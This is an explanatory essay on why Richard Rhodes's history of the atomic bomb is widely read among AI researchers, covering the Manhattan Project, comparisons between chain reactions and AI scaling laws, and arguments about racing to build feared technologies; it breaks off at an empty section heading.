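# WIRED on The Making of the Atomic Bomb as the AI World's Bible

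## What is the WIRED article, and what is the book it is about?

The technology magazine WIRED published "The AI Doomsday Bible Is a Book About the Atomic Bomb" in 2023. The book is Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), and the article's central claim is that this history has become revered reading among AI lab workers and AI safety researchers. This account is based on other published reports, not on the article's text.

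A history of physics can be called a "doomsday bible" in the loose sense of a book that members of a group press on one another and read for guidance. "Doomsday" fits both the bomb and the fear, held by many AI safety researchers, that people could build superintelligence before they know how to control it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Rhodes describes a small group of scientists who saw a terrible weapon coming years before it existed, argued about what to do, and then built it.

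Academic writers on AI have drawn on the same history for the same reason. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Several focus on the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some tried to control or even prevent it. Hatz notes that these works implicitly compare those years to the present, when AI researchers expect much more powerful systems soon.

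### The book and its author

Rhodes was a journalist from Kansas City who had already published several novels. By his own account, his only training in science was a Yale course that students called "Physics for Poets". When he started on the book, he found the early papers in nuclear physics clearly written and worked from them directly. He also interviewed or corresponded with 21 people who had taken part in the events, and drew on oral histories that the American Institute of Physics had collected. The book often quotes its characters for whole paragraphs.

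Simon & Schuster published the book in 1986 as an 886-page hardcover. It won the National Book Award, a National Book Critics Circle Award, and the 1988 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction. I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate who had advised the bomb project, called it an epic worthy of Milton. *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a reference guide from the American Institute of Physics's Physics History Network, still directs readers to the book as the most complete source on early fission research, but it also criticizes the book's emphasis, as do some historians.

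Roughly the first third of the book covers early twentieth-century physics. The rest follows the discovery of fission, the wartime programme, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Rhodes describes largely in the words of survivors. He later wrote three more volumes of nuclear history. *Dark Sun* (1995) covers Soviet espionage and the hydrogen bomb, *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) the Cold War arms race, and *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010) nuclear weapons after the Cold War. He has also retold much of the story in two long podcast interviews, Joseph Walker's *Richard Rhodes* and Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Rhodes*.

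### Szilard's idea

In 1933, Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist living in London as a refugee from Nazi Germany. The year before, he had read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel in which airmen throw atomic bombs from a biplane. Then he saw a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as moonshine.

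Rutherford had good reason. Nearly all the mass of an atom is in its nucleus, a tiny cluster of protons and neutrons. Physicists had mostly studied the nucleus by firing protons at it. Protons are positively charged and repel each other, so physicists needed large machines to get them moving fast enough to hit the nucleus. At best they chipped off a small piece, and the process used far more energy than it released.

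But James Chadwick, a British physicist who later helped steer Britain's bomb research, had discovered the neutron in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it, and even a slow neutron can enter one. Szilard thought there might be an element whose nucleus, on absorbing one neutron, would release energy and throw out two more. Those two could enter two other nuclei, which would release four, and so on in a chain reaction.

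It mattered so much because the number of splittings can grow exponentially. Suppose each splitting nucleus causes, on average, *k* others to split. A single splitting then leads to *k*ⁿ splittings in the *n*th generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out; if it is exactly 1, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a power reactor; and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Rhodes likes to say that the Hiroshima bomb took 80 generations. With *k* equal to 2, the eightieth generation alone contains about 1.2 × 10²⁴ splittings, and all the generations together contain about 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the whole sequence takes about a millionth of a second.

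Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave this way. He began his experiments with very light elements, at the wrong end of the periodic table. Rhodes told Walker that if Szilard had started with uranium, he would have succeeded at once, and that this would have been a tragedy because Hitler had just taken power and other governments had not yet understood the danger.

### Berlin, December 1938

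Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the missing reaction by accident. They were bombarding uranium with neutrons, hoping to make new, heavier elements, but in their chemical analysis they kept finding barium, which is a little over half as heavy as uranium. Nobody had ever seen a nucleus change by more than a step or two along the periodic table, and the two men suspected at first that they had contaminated the sample.

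They wrote to Lise Meitner, the physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany earlier that year. Meitner was spending Christmas in a small Swedish town with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Bohr, a Dane and one of the founders of quantum physics, had proposed that a nucleus resembles a drop of liquid. Meitner and Frisch realized what this implied during a walk in the snow.

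A uranium nucleus contains 92 protons that repel one another, and a short-range attraction called the strong force only just holds them together. Rhodes compares the nucleus to a balloon full of water. When a neutron enters, the balloon wobbles and sometimes stretches into a dumbbell shape. The two ends then repel each other too strongly for the thin waist to hold, and the nucleus splits in two. Together, the fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron, because some of the mass has turned into energy, according to Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*². Splitting one nucleus releases tens of millions of times more energy than burning one atom of fuel. Frisch named the process "fission" after asking an American biologist for the word for a cell dividing in two.

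### Open publication

None of this was secret. Hahn and Strassmann published on 6 January 1939, and Meitner and Frisch their explanation on 11 February, according to the Atomic Archive, an online library of nuclear history. Bohr carried the news to New York by ship in mid-January, and on the 26th he and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington. Newspapers around the world ran stories about ocean liners that would cross the Atlantic on a glass of fuel.

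Other laboratories could repeat the experiment within days because they already had the equipment. Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, read about it in a barber's chair and ran to his laboratory with his hair half cut. A student of his colleague, the theorist J. Robert Oppenheimer, later told Rhodes that Oppenheimer had a rough sketch of a bomb on his blackboard within a week of hearing the news.

Szilard, who had moved to New York, immediately began urging physicists to keep their results secret. That spring, they did not yet know whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, and if so, whether it released enough to make up for those that escaped or that other atoms absorbed. In March, two teams at Columbia University and one in Paris measured numbers high enough for a chain reaction. The physicists discussed withholding these findings, but the Paris team published, which ended the discussion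 for the time being.

One remaining obstacle probably slowed things down more than any agreement among physicists did. In February 1939, Bohr worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a rare form (isotope) that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. The common form, uranium-238, mostly absorbs neutrons. The two are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight, so they are very hard to separate. Natural uranium might sustain a controlled reaction if a material such as graphite slowed the neutrons down. But a practical bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235, and in 1939 nobody had separated even a visible amount of it.

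### The fear of a German bomb

Germany had the discovery, good physicists and uranium mines in the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia it had annexed in October 1938. Many of the physicists who worried about this were refugees from Hitler. In the summer of 1939 Szilard and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, went to Albert Einstein, whose name a president would recognise. Szilard drafted a letter to Franklin Roosevelt, and Einstein signed it on 2 August. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that uranium might become "a new and important source of energy in the immediate future". He also raised the possibility of extremely powerful bombs and, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium.

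War broke out in Europe a month later, and the letter did not reach Roosevelt until 11 October. He set up a committee, which promised $6,000 for research but did not pay it until the following year. Szilard had estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000.

The British moved faster, thanks to two refugees. Frisch was by now in Birmingham, working with Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist. In early 1940 they calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need, and were startled by how little it was. The Physics History Network gives their figure as about 5 kilograms, while Rhodes, speaking to Patel, remembered it as a single pound and put the true requirement at about 125 pounds. People had been imagining tons of uranium, but on any of these figures an aeroplane could carry the bomb. Frisch and Peierls explained their reasoning in a secret memorandum, which led the British government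 to form a committee codenamed MAUD, whose members included Chadwick. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was likely to work.

The British findings changed minds in Washington. Roosevelt heard about them on 9 October 1941 and authorised preliminary planning for a full-scale effort to build a bomb. Two months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war.

### The Manhattan Project

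The Manhattan Project was the secret, US-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and gave command to Leslie Groves, a general from its Corps of Engineers. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed, built and tested the weapons. Rhodes made a point of telling Walker that Groves ran the whole project and Oppenheimer ran one part of it, though people often credit Oppenheimer with all of it. By Rhodes's count, about 600,000 people worked on the project in all, including construction workers.

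Most of them were building and running factories, because the bottleneck was fissile material. The project pursued two routes at once. One was to separate uranium-235 from natural uranium in enormous plants. The other was to make plutonium, a new element that chemists at Berkeley had isolated in 1941, which splits as readily as uranium-235. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, so this route first required a working chain reaction. Fermi's team achieved one in Chicago in December 1942.

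Secrecy was now strict, but Soviet scientists noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and correctly inferred a bomb programme. Soviet spies also got inside the project. The German programme made little progress and never produced a working reactor. Its physicists tried graphite that was too impure, then turned to heavy water, a rare form of water whose only large source was a plant in Norway. Norwegian saboteurs, working with the British, destroyed the plant's equipment and later sank the ferry carrying its remaining stock.

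The Allies did not know this for most of the war. When it became clear in 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project. Rhodes knows of no other scientist who left for that reason. Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Los Alamos scientists as an adviser. By 1944 he was pressing Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy before the weapon existed, but he did not persuade them.

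Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb was ready. On 16 July the project tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Nobody had tested its design at full power because there was enough uranium for only one bomb. A plutonium bomb followed on Nagasaki on 9 August. Rhodes told Walker that planners had excluded a few cities from the firebombing that was destroying the rest of urban Japan, and that Groves wanted flat ground so the blast could spread fully and show what the weapon did. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people, most of them by fire, according to Rhodes. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue over whether it would have surrendered without the bombs, and Rhodes doubts that anyone can know.

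## How do we know that AI researchers revere the book, and what do they see in it?

The evidence is a handful of interviews, articles and blog posts, mostly from 2023. Most of the later ones concern a single company, Anthropic. These sources are good evidence that the book has devoted readers among the people building AI, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

### The reports of 2023

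The earliest dated source is an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, released on 23 May 2023. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, told Rhodes that his history had become "a cult classic in AI", which Rhodes said he hadn't known. Patel explained that people working on AI were huge fans and had recommended the book to him. He was in a position to know, having recently interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI. But he named no readers, and podcast hosts tend to be generous to their guests.

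The claim appeared in print two months later, on 20 July 2023, when Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *The Real Lesson From "The Making of the Atomic Bomb"* that a generation of AI researchers treated the book like a Bible. Four days later, Marketplace published *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), an interview with Vox correspondent Dylan Matthews. Matthews said that histories of the Manhattan Project had become required reading among some researchers, and that leaders at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had described the risks of AI in nuclear terms. His account supports the claim about Rhodes only indirectly, because he was talking about histories of the project in general.

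The film *Oppenheimer* opened in the same week as Warzel's article, which made a story about AI researchers reading a book on the bomb easy to place. Two months earlier, Patel had begun his interview with Rhodes by asking what he thought of the trailer. The burst of coverage in 2023 therefore partly reflects the film's publicity and doesn't show that the number of readers suddenly rose.

Two items come from readers. An undated blog post, *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, is by someone who works on AI governance and had noticed the book getting "lots of attention in AI circles lately". In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, August 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that he had heard great things about the book, finally read it on holiday, and found it as good as people said. His post is useful because it is a first-hand account of what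 one researcher took from the book, while most of the other reports describe what unnamed people think of it.

### Anthropic's book club

The later evidence is more specific and comes almost entirely from Anthropic. In April 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast that asks each guest to recommend books. He chose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the science-fiction series *The Expanse*, and *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. On 10 June 2026, in Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, the journalist Emily Chang suggested to him that Rhodes's book was one of his favourites, and he confirmed it.

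In August 2026 Cory Weinberg of The Information visited Rhodes, now 89, at home in Seattle and reported that the book had become essential reading for Anthropic's employees. The company's book club had ordered 100 copies, and in late 2025 Rhodes had travelled to San Francisco with his wife to speak to its members. He told them he was less alarmed about AI than many of them are. He has never met Amodei.

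This is the best-supported item, because it has a number, an event and a named witness, but it is easy to exaggerate. Amodei told Chang in 2026 that he had about 3,000 employees, or one copy for every thirty. The proportion was somewhat higher when the club placed its order, because the company was smaller, and some people presumably owned the book already. But many people who receive an 886-page history at work will not finish it.

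None of these accounts rests on a survey, and none reports anything like the book club at another frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A survey of randomly chosen staff at several labs could show how many have read the book and what they did differently as a result. Without one, Patel's "cult classic" is probably the best description available. The evidence supports strong feeling among a minority, while "Bible" suggests that everyone in the field owns the book.

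### A small field that saw it coming

The book's admirers name several of its attractions. One is its picture of a tiny, obscure profession that suddenly matters to everyone. Rhodes told Patel that there were about a thousand physicists in the world in 1900. In the late 1930s Luis Alvarez used to tell people at cocktail parties that his degree was in chemistry, to avoid having to explain what physics was. Within a decade physicists had helped to end a war. They were also young, with an average age of 27 at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer, at 39, was old by comparison.

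AI researchers recognise themselves in this. Patel described a friend at an AI company who specialises in making training chips run as efficiently as possible. Few people can do this, and the friend is in enormous demand. Patel was reminded of the engineers who worked on separating uranium isotopes, whose narrow expertise had interested few people until it became essential to the Manhattan Project.

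Patel also chose Sutskever as AI's counterpart to Szilard. In 2012, Sutskever helped build AlexNet, a neural network that recognised the contents of photographs far better than earlier programs. According to Patel, Sutskever saw from then on that making such networks larger would eventually lead to human-level intelligence.

When Chang asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, he replied that he identified most with Szilard. He called Oppenheimer "a failure case", because he does not think the world will get through this period by relying on "larger-than-life personalities" who put themselves at the centre of events. He said it will end well only if there are checks and balances everywhere.

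Amodei has some reason to compare himself to Szilard. He and his colleagues at OpenAI studied how models improve with scale when, he says, few people believed that scale was what mattered. Like Szilard, he saw a growth curve early and worried about where it led. But Szilard never controlled any part of the Manhattan Project, and Amodei runs a company that investors value at almost a trillion dollars. His power is much closer to that of Oppenheimer or General Groves. By identifying with the outsider who gave the warning, he may be drawing a useful lesson about humility, or he may be choosing the more flattering comparison. The interview doesn't give enough evidence to tell which.

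### Science from the inside, and its consequences

Another attraction is that Rhodes explains how the work was done. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, written by a governance specialist, suggests that developers may like the book so much because a large part of it is about doing science and engineering while thinking about what they will lead to. For people in governance, the notes recommend the last few chapters, in which scientists and officials begin to confront what the weapon means for world politics, and, even more strongly, Rhodes's sequel *Dark Sun*.

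Barak could not remember a book that combined popular science and history so well. He was most struck by how much the government staked on theory. When it approved the project, nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, and the world's stock of separated uranium-235 and plutonium was minuscule. Officials relied on pen-and-paper calculations by scientists who were candid about what they did not know. The government trusted these scientists' physics but spied on them continually because it distrusted their politics. It then spent about $2 billion on the project, almost 1 per cent of American GDP at the time. Whenever there were several possible methods, the project pursued all of them at once in case some failed. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent 15,000 tons of silver to wire one of the uranium separation plants.

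This story appeals to anyone at a company that is spending billions based on a curve. But Barak also stresses how many unexpected obstacles lay between the theory and the bomb, and how much the project depended on putting talented people together. He mentions that Oppenheimer made time to meet Edward Teller every week, and takes this as a sign that attention to the scientists' feelings helped make him a good director.

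Finally, readers mention the moral weight of the subject, which is the hardest theme to separate from the others. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian theorist at Los Alamos, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "in the midst of the darkest part of our science", though physics had once seemed almost a spiritual quest. The eyewitness accounts from Hiroshima affected Barak in a way that casualty figures could not. After reading them, he found it hard to see how anyone could want a bomb a hundred or a thousand times more powerful, yet governments went on to build one. For researchers who think AI could do comparable harm, Rhodes's book is one of the few serious treatments of people in a similar position.

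### Is a scaling law like a chain reaction?

Patel draws the most precise comparison from the book. Szilard noticed that one simple mechanism, repeated often enough, would lead to an explosion. In AI, Patel told Rhodes, the first hint was that a neural network can teach itself any function. Then came scaling laws, measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. They suggest how much better a model will get at predicting text and reasoning if a developer makes it a given number of times bigger. Extending the curve another two orders of magnitude leads to something that looks like human-level intelligence. Patel said that people in the field must feel they are at "page 400", a little under halfway through the book.

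Both halves of the comparison involve a curve that a few people took seriously before others did. The curves themselves are very different. A typical scaling law has the form

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

Here *L* is the model's error when it predicts text, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *E* is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. Researchers find *E*, *A* and α by training a series of models and fitting a curve to the results. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Ten times the computing power would reduce the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times, Patel's two orders of magnitude, would reduce it by about 21 per cent.

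So the law itself describes diminishing returns, because error falls slowly as the inputs multiply. Progress over time can still look exponential because companies have kept multiplying the inputs. Amodei said in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that Anthropic plans for its computing power to grow tenfold each year. Ezra's Bookshelf's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), a page about Amodei's appearance on Klein's podcast, conflates the law with progress over time, as is common, when it says that he and his colleagues found AI getting better "exponentially" with more data.

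A chain reaction needs no such help. The neutrons from one generation start the next, so nobody has to pay for each of a bomb's eighty doublings. Once physicists had measured how many neutrons a fission releases, they could calculate the reaction's growth. They also understood that it would end because the uranium heats up and expands, letting more neutrons escape until each fission causes, on average, fewer than one other. Since every fission releases roughly the same energy, they could estimate the size of the explosion from the number of fissions.

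The formula for a scaling law gives the error in predicting text, but nothing in it plays that last role, so a separate argument has to connect this error to what a model can do. Barak similarly contrasts how hard the bomb was to build with how easy it was to predict. He says that AI researchers can forecast near-term scores on particular tests fairly well but have much less idea what those scores will mean in the world. He especially criticizes people who fill this gap with opinion polls of scientists, which he compares to "cargo cult science". A commenter on his post goes further and suggests that AI is in the position physics would have been in if someone had discovered fission before Galileo or Newton.

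Barak is a little too generous in crediting the physicists with estimates that were right to within an order of magnitude. If Rhodes is right about how much uranium a bomb needed, even the higher version of Frisch and Peierls's 1940 figure was too low by a factor of at least eleven. But the conclusion that mattered, that an aeroplane could carry the bomb, was still correct.

The people who extrapolated from scaling curves have a comparable defence. They had no theory of why the curves should continue, but they expected rapid progress and got it. By June 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, could tell Chang that Claude had written all of his code for at least six months. The method succeeded, but it provides a different kind of knowledge from the physicists', because a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding.

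Cherny's remark also suggests a better candidate for the chain reaction than the scaling laws. Amodei says that Anthropic now uses Claude to help develop its next models. If each model speeds up work on its successor by more than the previous model did, AI progress would accelerate itself, as a fission chain reaction does. The scaling laws cannot show whether this is happening, because they describe how a model's performance depends on computing power, not whether people or AI do the development work.

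Barak himself sees the likeness in how quickly a technology becomes cheaper. The Manhattan Project was expensive mainly because it was rushed, attempting the bomb as soon as anyone could have built it. After the war, many countries built one, or got close, for much less. Barak thinks advances generally move over time "from being impossible to being inevitable".

He expects the same of AI, partly because current training methods seem wasteful. If a model has *N* adjustable numbers and is trained on an amount of data proportional to *N*, the total work grows as *N*², because each piece of data passes through the entire model. But each piece can add only a fixed amount of information on average, so Barak thinks absorbing it should not take work proportional to *N*. If someone finds a way to avoid this waste, the same ability will cost far less, and more companies and countries will be able to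 afford it.

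## What does the book suggest about why people build what they fear?

Barak's idea that technologies pass from impossible to inevitable matters morally, because people who expect a weapon to arrive anyway have less reason to refuse to build it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) searches Rhodes's book for reasons like this one. He wants to explain why many people at frontier labs keep working on superintelligence even though they think it might destroy civilisation. He finds the physicists' reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will almost certainly build it.

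### "It was coming anyway"

In a foreword that Tallarita quotes, Rhodes says scientists could not have hidden nuclear energy from politicians and generals, because it was a fact about the world that scientists now had the instruments to find. Bohr called knowledge the basis of civilisation, and Rhodes adds that nobody can have only the benevolent kind. Oppenheimer said that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them".

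In the spring of 1941, James Chadwick realised that a bomb was inevitable, because other countries would soon have the same ideas and one of them would act. He began taking sleeping pills, and in 1969 he told an interviewer that he doubted he had gone a night without them in 28 years. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

Tallarita goes too far in saying that if the bomb was inevitable, there is no point in asking whether anyone should have built it. Even if somebody was bound to build it, that would leave open who built it, when, and whether a particular person should help.

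There is good evidence that somebody would have built the bomb. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that all five major powers in the war tried to build one. Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Rhodes told Patel that the bomb would have been "essentially inevitable" even without the war, though it might have taken longer.

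The date, however, depended on a few people. When Britain sent its MAUD report to Washington, Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, an influential Berkeley physicist, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Ord calculates that the US government then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. He thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without the British.

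The first test of the bomb came three weeks before Hiroshima. Rhodes told Patel that the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria did more than the bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. If Rhodes is right, delaying the bomb by a year might have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although the firebombing would have continued until the war ended.

Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, is more sceptical. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He expects a pause in AI to have a similar effect by letting rivals catch up, and can't say whether that would be better or worse. But he says people can choose how to use a technology even if they can't prevent it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Swedish scientists who had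 worked on a bomb told Rhodes that they saw little point in continuing once two Soviet hydrogen bombs could destroy their country. Their decision is hard to reconcile with Barak's remark that people will build any weapon they can.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

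On that estimate, Anthropic has given the world almost no extra time. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks well, or if its competitors follow. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's essay also sets out what he thinks AI legislation should contain. A law could slow Anthropic's competitors, which the company cannot do by itself.

Some critics distrust the idea of inevitability. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls it a story that technology leaders promote, along with the claim that only they can keep everyone safe. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Ord's history supports this, but most of the people he lists used their influence to speed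 up work on a bomb, and those who tried to restrain the weapon had much less success.

### "The enemy will get there first"

Frisch and Peierls's memorandum is the clearest statement of this argument in the book, partly because it begins as an argument against the bomb. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that their "super-bomb" would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy life over an area the size of a city centre. In the passages that Tallarita quotes, they reason as follows:

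- The weapon would be "practically irresistible", because no structure could withstand it.
- Wind would spread radioactive material, so Britain probably couldn't use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians. This might make it unsuitable as a British weapon.
- Germany might already be developing one.
- If Germany had the bomb, or was going to have it, no shelter could protect people on a large scale. The best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

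Frisch and Peierls therefore urged Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They also thought it possible that nobody in Germany had had the idea. In that case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, it was vital to keep their document secret, because a rumour could give a German scientist the clue.

Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb, but their argument for building one didn't require much. If *p* is the probability that a rival succeeds and *L* is the harm if it alone has the weapon, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. When *L* is Hitler ruling the world, even a small *p* seems to justify almost any effort. But this calculation ignores that racing may raise *p*, because the rival may notice and hurry too. It also ignores that the country ends up with a weapon it can use on somebody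 else. Frisch and Peierls proposed the bomb as a deterrent against Germany, but the United States dropped it on Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

Ord takes the threat of a German bomb seriously. The German war office had a secret nuclear project by April 1939. Its physicists understood the potential of plutonium by July 1940, and in April 1942 they showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also had the money, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

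Germany lacked exceptional scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven out. The physicists who remained didn't press the government to expand the work, and Germany gave up its bomb programme in 1942. For most of the war, they used an inefficient design for their test reactors, with the uranium arranged in layers. They didn't try a better one until February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived. Bohr had brought Los Alamos a sketch by Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist. It showed a reactor, and Hans Bethe, one of the senior theorists there, asked whether the Germans were planning to throw a reactor at them.

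Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so nearly all of the project took place after Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, had dropped out of the race to build a bomb.

Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies did so little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings. He writes that once some American scientists had a working reactor, they feared that the Germans had built one years earlier and might use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the leading physicists were working out how to do this themselves, including which isotopes were easy to make and readily absorbed by human organs. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try it.

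In 1947 Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he would have done nothing. Ord still thinks it was reasonable to race, given what people knew. He also doubts that better information would always have slowed the race. Before 1942, it would probably have hurried the Americans. And if the Germans had known in 1942 how serious the American programme was, they would very likely have expanded their own.

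The argument didn't end with Germany. Soviet scientists told Rhodes that they had built their bomb because the Americans had one and no country should have a monopoly. They built it for Stalin even though they considered him a monster. Tallarita adds that governments came to treat nuclear weapons as markers of national power, a motive that doesn't depend on fear.

People in AI make the same argument when they say that a less careful company, or China, will build superintelligence if they don't. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about Rhodes's sequel, describes America as racing a communist rival because each expects the technology to give the other the upper hand. This race is probably not imaginary in the way the German one was, because AI companies sell their models and can test one another's. It is much harder for a company to know whether a rival would slow down if it did. A company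 that assumes the rival wouldn't could repeat the mistake of the 1940s in another form.

### Why almost nobody stopped

Joseph Rotblat did stop working on the bomb. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, on hearing that Germany had been defeated, but that date is almost certainly wrong. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he came to Los Alamos at the beginning of 1944 and left by the end of the year. The introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* also gives late 1944.

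The difference matters because it means he left while Germany was still fighting. As soon as he arrived, he saw how enormous the American effort was and realised that Germany could not be matching it in the middle of a war. His colleagues could have drawn the same conclusion. The Nuclear Museum's profile describes another reason for leaving. According to Rotblat, Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, Holdren agrees with Rhodes that nobody else left on moral grounds.

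CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few others asked whether they should continue, since they also knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. By 1944 many of them had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, but they were under pressure to finish quickly. When recruiting young physicists, Oppenheimer had also given them a reason that did not depend on Germany, telling them that the work would certainly end this war and might end all war.

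Politicians had their own reasons to keep going. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb on a city.

Scientists who believed that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan had a reason to stay, whether or not they were right, and others protested, so it would be unfair to say that they were just carried along. The day after the first test, when the bomb was already finished, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it until Japan had been publicly offered full terms of surrender, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Einstein agreed with the petition but did not sign it because the army had kept him out of the project as a security risk, according to Physics World's *Destroyers of the world*. The petition went through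 Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman. Groves had many of the signatories fired.

Nielsen (2023) describes an AI equivalent in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*. Nielsen, a scientist who worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s and has also worked on AI, met a senior employee of a well-known AI startup at a party. This person put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50 per cent. When Nielsen asked why they then worked at an AI company, they replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

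This is one anonymous remark, and Nielsen says it was unusually stark. But he often meets people who fear AI and build it anyway, and he finds some of their justifications thoughtful and too many self-serving. Others accept the risk. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, predicts an age of abundance but also sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots murder everyone.

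Manhattan Project scientists also faced a possible human extinction, but they treated it differently. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, recalled thinking it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. Further calculations convinced the group that this could not happen. Ord isn't fully reassured, because secrecy ruled out any outside check. He points out that Los Alamos scientists got a different calculation badly wrong in 1954, when a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Compton was prepared to give up a race against Hitler over a risk that his colleagues soon judged to be nil, whereas Nielsen's acquaintance kept the job despite putting the risk at 50 per cent.

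A simpler explanation may be that people don't quite believe their own forecasts. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, then reassured them that this was unlikely. Similarly, Tallarita admits that he read about the danger of superintelligence in 2015 and finds it plausible, but that it hasn't changed his life in any meaningful way.

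Some AI researchers do quit. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Philbrick (2026) reports that an Anthropic safety researcher had quit earlier that year. Coxon could explain his reasons publicly the same day, unlike Rotblat, whom Groves threatened with arrest.

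### What secrecy stopped

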